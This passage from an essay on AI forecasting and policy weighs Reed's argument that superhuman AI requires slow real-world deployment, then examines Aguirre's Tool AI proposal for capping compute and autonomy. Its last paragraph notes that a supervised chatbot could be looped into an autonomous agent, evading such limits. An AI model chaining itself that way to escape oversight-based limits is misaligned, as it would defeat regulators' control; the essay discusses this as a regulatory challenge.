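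Reed thinks better simulation can't supply every missing signal, because some of the information does not exist yet. A company can't know which of two new products people will prefer until people can buy them. He credits this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He concludes that AI would have to become superhuman in most fields through slow and expensive use in the real economy, and that an isolated data centre would produce only the appearance of superintelligence.

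### Testing Reed's argument

METR's results on hard-to-score tasks fit the argument well, and Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as unsurprised that models fall short on open-ended work. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites a similar view from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR had noticed that agents did better on a newer set of tasks called MirrorCode than on its standard set. METR suggested that the new tasks had precise specifications, or that developers were already training on similar ones. Either explanation would fit Reed's argument, which depends on measurable goals and practice.

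These results show where models are weak now, but Reed's argument depends on the weakness lasting until companies put the models to work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models had improved on such tasks, which suggests that it may not last. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores is stronger evidence against his argument, because it came within months of his essay and in unfamiliar games. A model that learns quickly can therefore need very little practice. But a game responds immediately to every move and has a definite end, while a voter or a patient may give no clear signal for years.

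Evidence about the speed of AI research is less decisive than it appears. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent a further one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Reed can accept the estimate, because he doubts only that faster AI research will quickly produce superhuman skill in other fields. The comparison also relies on an index of benchmark scores, a kind of measure he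 distrusts.

The strongest reply is that a general model might learn new jobs as efficiently as people do. *Automation's Asymptote*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, calls this the standard objection. A new employee has no record of a firm's particular problems either, but can usually learn the job within months. A model that learned as well could be deployed without training for a particular job and soon become competent. Reed answers that researchers could not tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. That is a good reason to doubt that they would find a perfect method, but a method that worked on thousands of unrelated simulated tasks might be good enough.

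Developers also sell general models to businesses in many fields, and some of these customers will share data. Reed notes that a developer could even build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. His argument therefore supports a delay between programming and other fields, but we can't tell from it how long the delay would be.

Other writers expect much faster change. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), thinks a large population of superhuman agents would likely develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch objects that people in this debate spend too little time on what such technologies would take to build. *Rebooting the Singularity* describes a paper, written with Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, that defends the possibility of very rapid progress against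 recent sceptics. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence. It also mentions a shortage of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding better algorithms as possible obstacles to rapid progress.

Reed's and Drexler's views are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Designers can test the ramp's hinge in a simulator, but they need sales and complaints to learn whether carers use the ramp. Drexler included that feedback in his design process, and he expected basic AI research to need much less human guidance than product development. If Reed is right, automated research would quickly produce services for work that a computer can check, and developers would then enter other industries one at a time. Reed thinks OpenAI or Anthropic might do this. The result would be much like the original forecast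 of success in one domain after another, except that a general model would do the work.

### Narrow systems as a choice

Drexler thought there was little practical reason to build general agents. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sees enormous incentives to build them, because a company that could replace most workers would compete for a share of about $100 trillion in annual economic output. He argues that governments should prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

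Aguirre's alternative is what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable as long as it lacks at least one of the three properties. For example, AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, and a driverless taxi acts on its own but only drives. A general chatbot could also qualify if a person supervised it closely. He expects tools like these to bring most of the benefits people want from AI, including faster science and better medicine.

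Aguirre proposes to enforce the limit mainly through computing power. Developers would have to report how much they use, and the law would cap both the total used to train a model and the rate used to run it. The first cap limits how capable a model can become, and the second limits how fast it can act. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could require them to build some of the controls into the hardware. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Makers of more limited systems would be shielded from this liability. The most powerful systems would need safety guarantees before anyone developed them. Aguirre leaves open building more independent systems later, once people know how to do so safely.

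The most obvious objection is that general systems are already in wide use. Aguirre acknowledged in March 2025 that ChatGPT and its rivals had matched typical humans on a wide variety of tasks. His proposal allowed for such systems, because it permits generality as long as autonomy or intelligence stays limited. But models of this kind have since become considerably more autonomous and intelligent. A limit that would have restricted only future products in 2025 might now mean withdrawing tools that businesses use every day. Governments would also have to keep lowering any caps on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it.

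Combinations of permitted tools may be harder still to regulate. Aguirre would allow people to join tools into larger systems under human oversight, and Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A general chatbot that waits for instructions could count as a tool, but its owner could connect it to a program that feeds the chatbot's plans back to it as instructions, much as Dai described in 2019. Regulators would have to examine how people connect and use these models, as well as how much computing went into training them.
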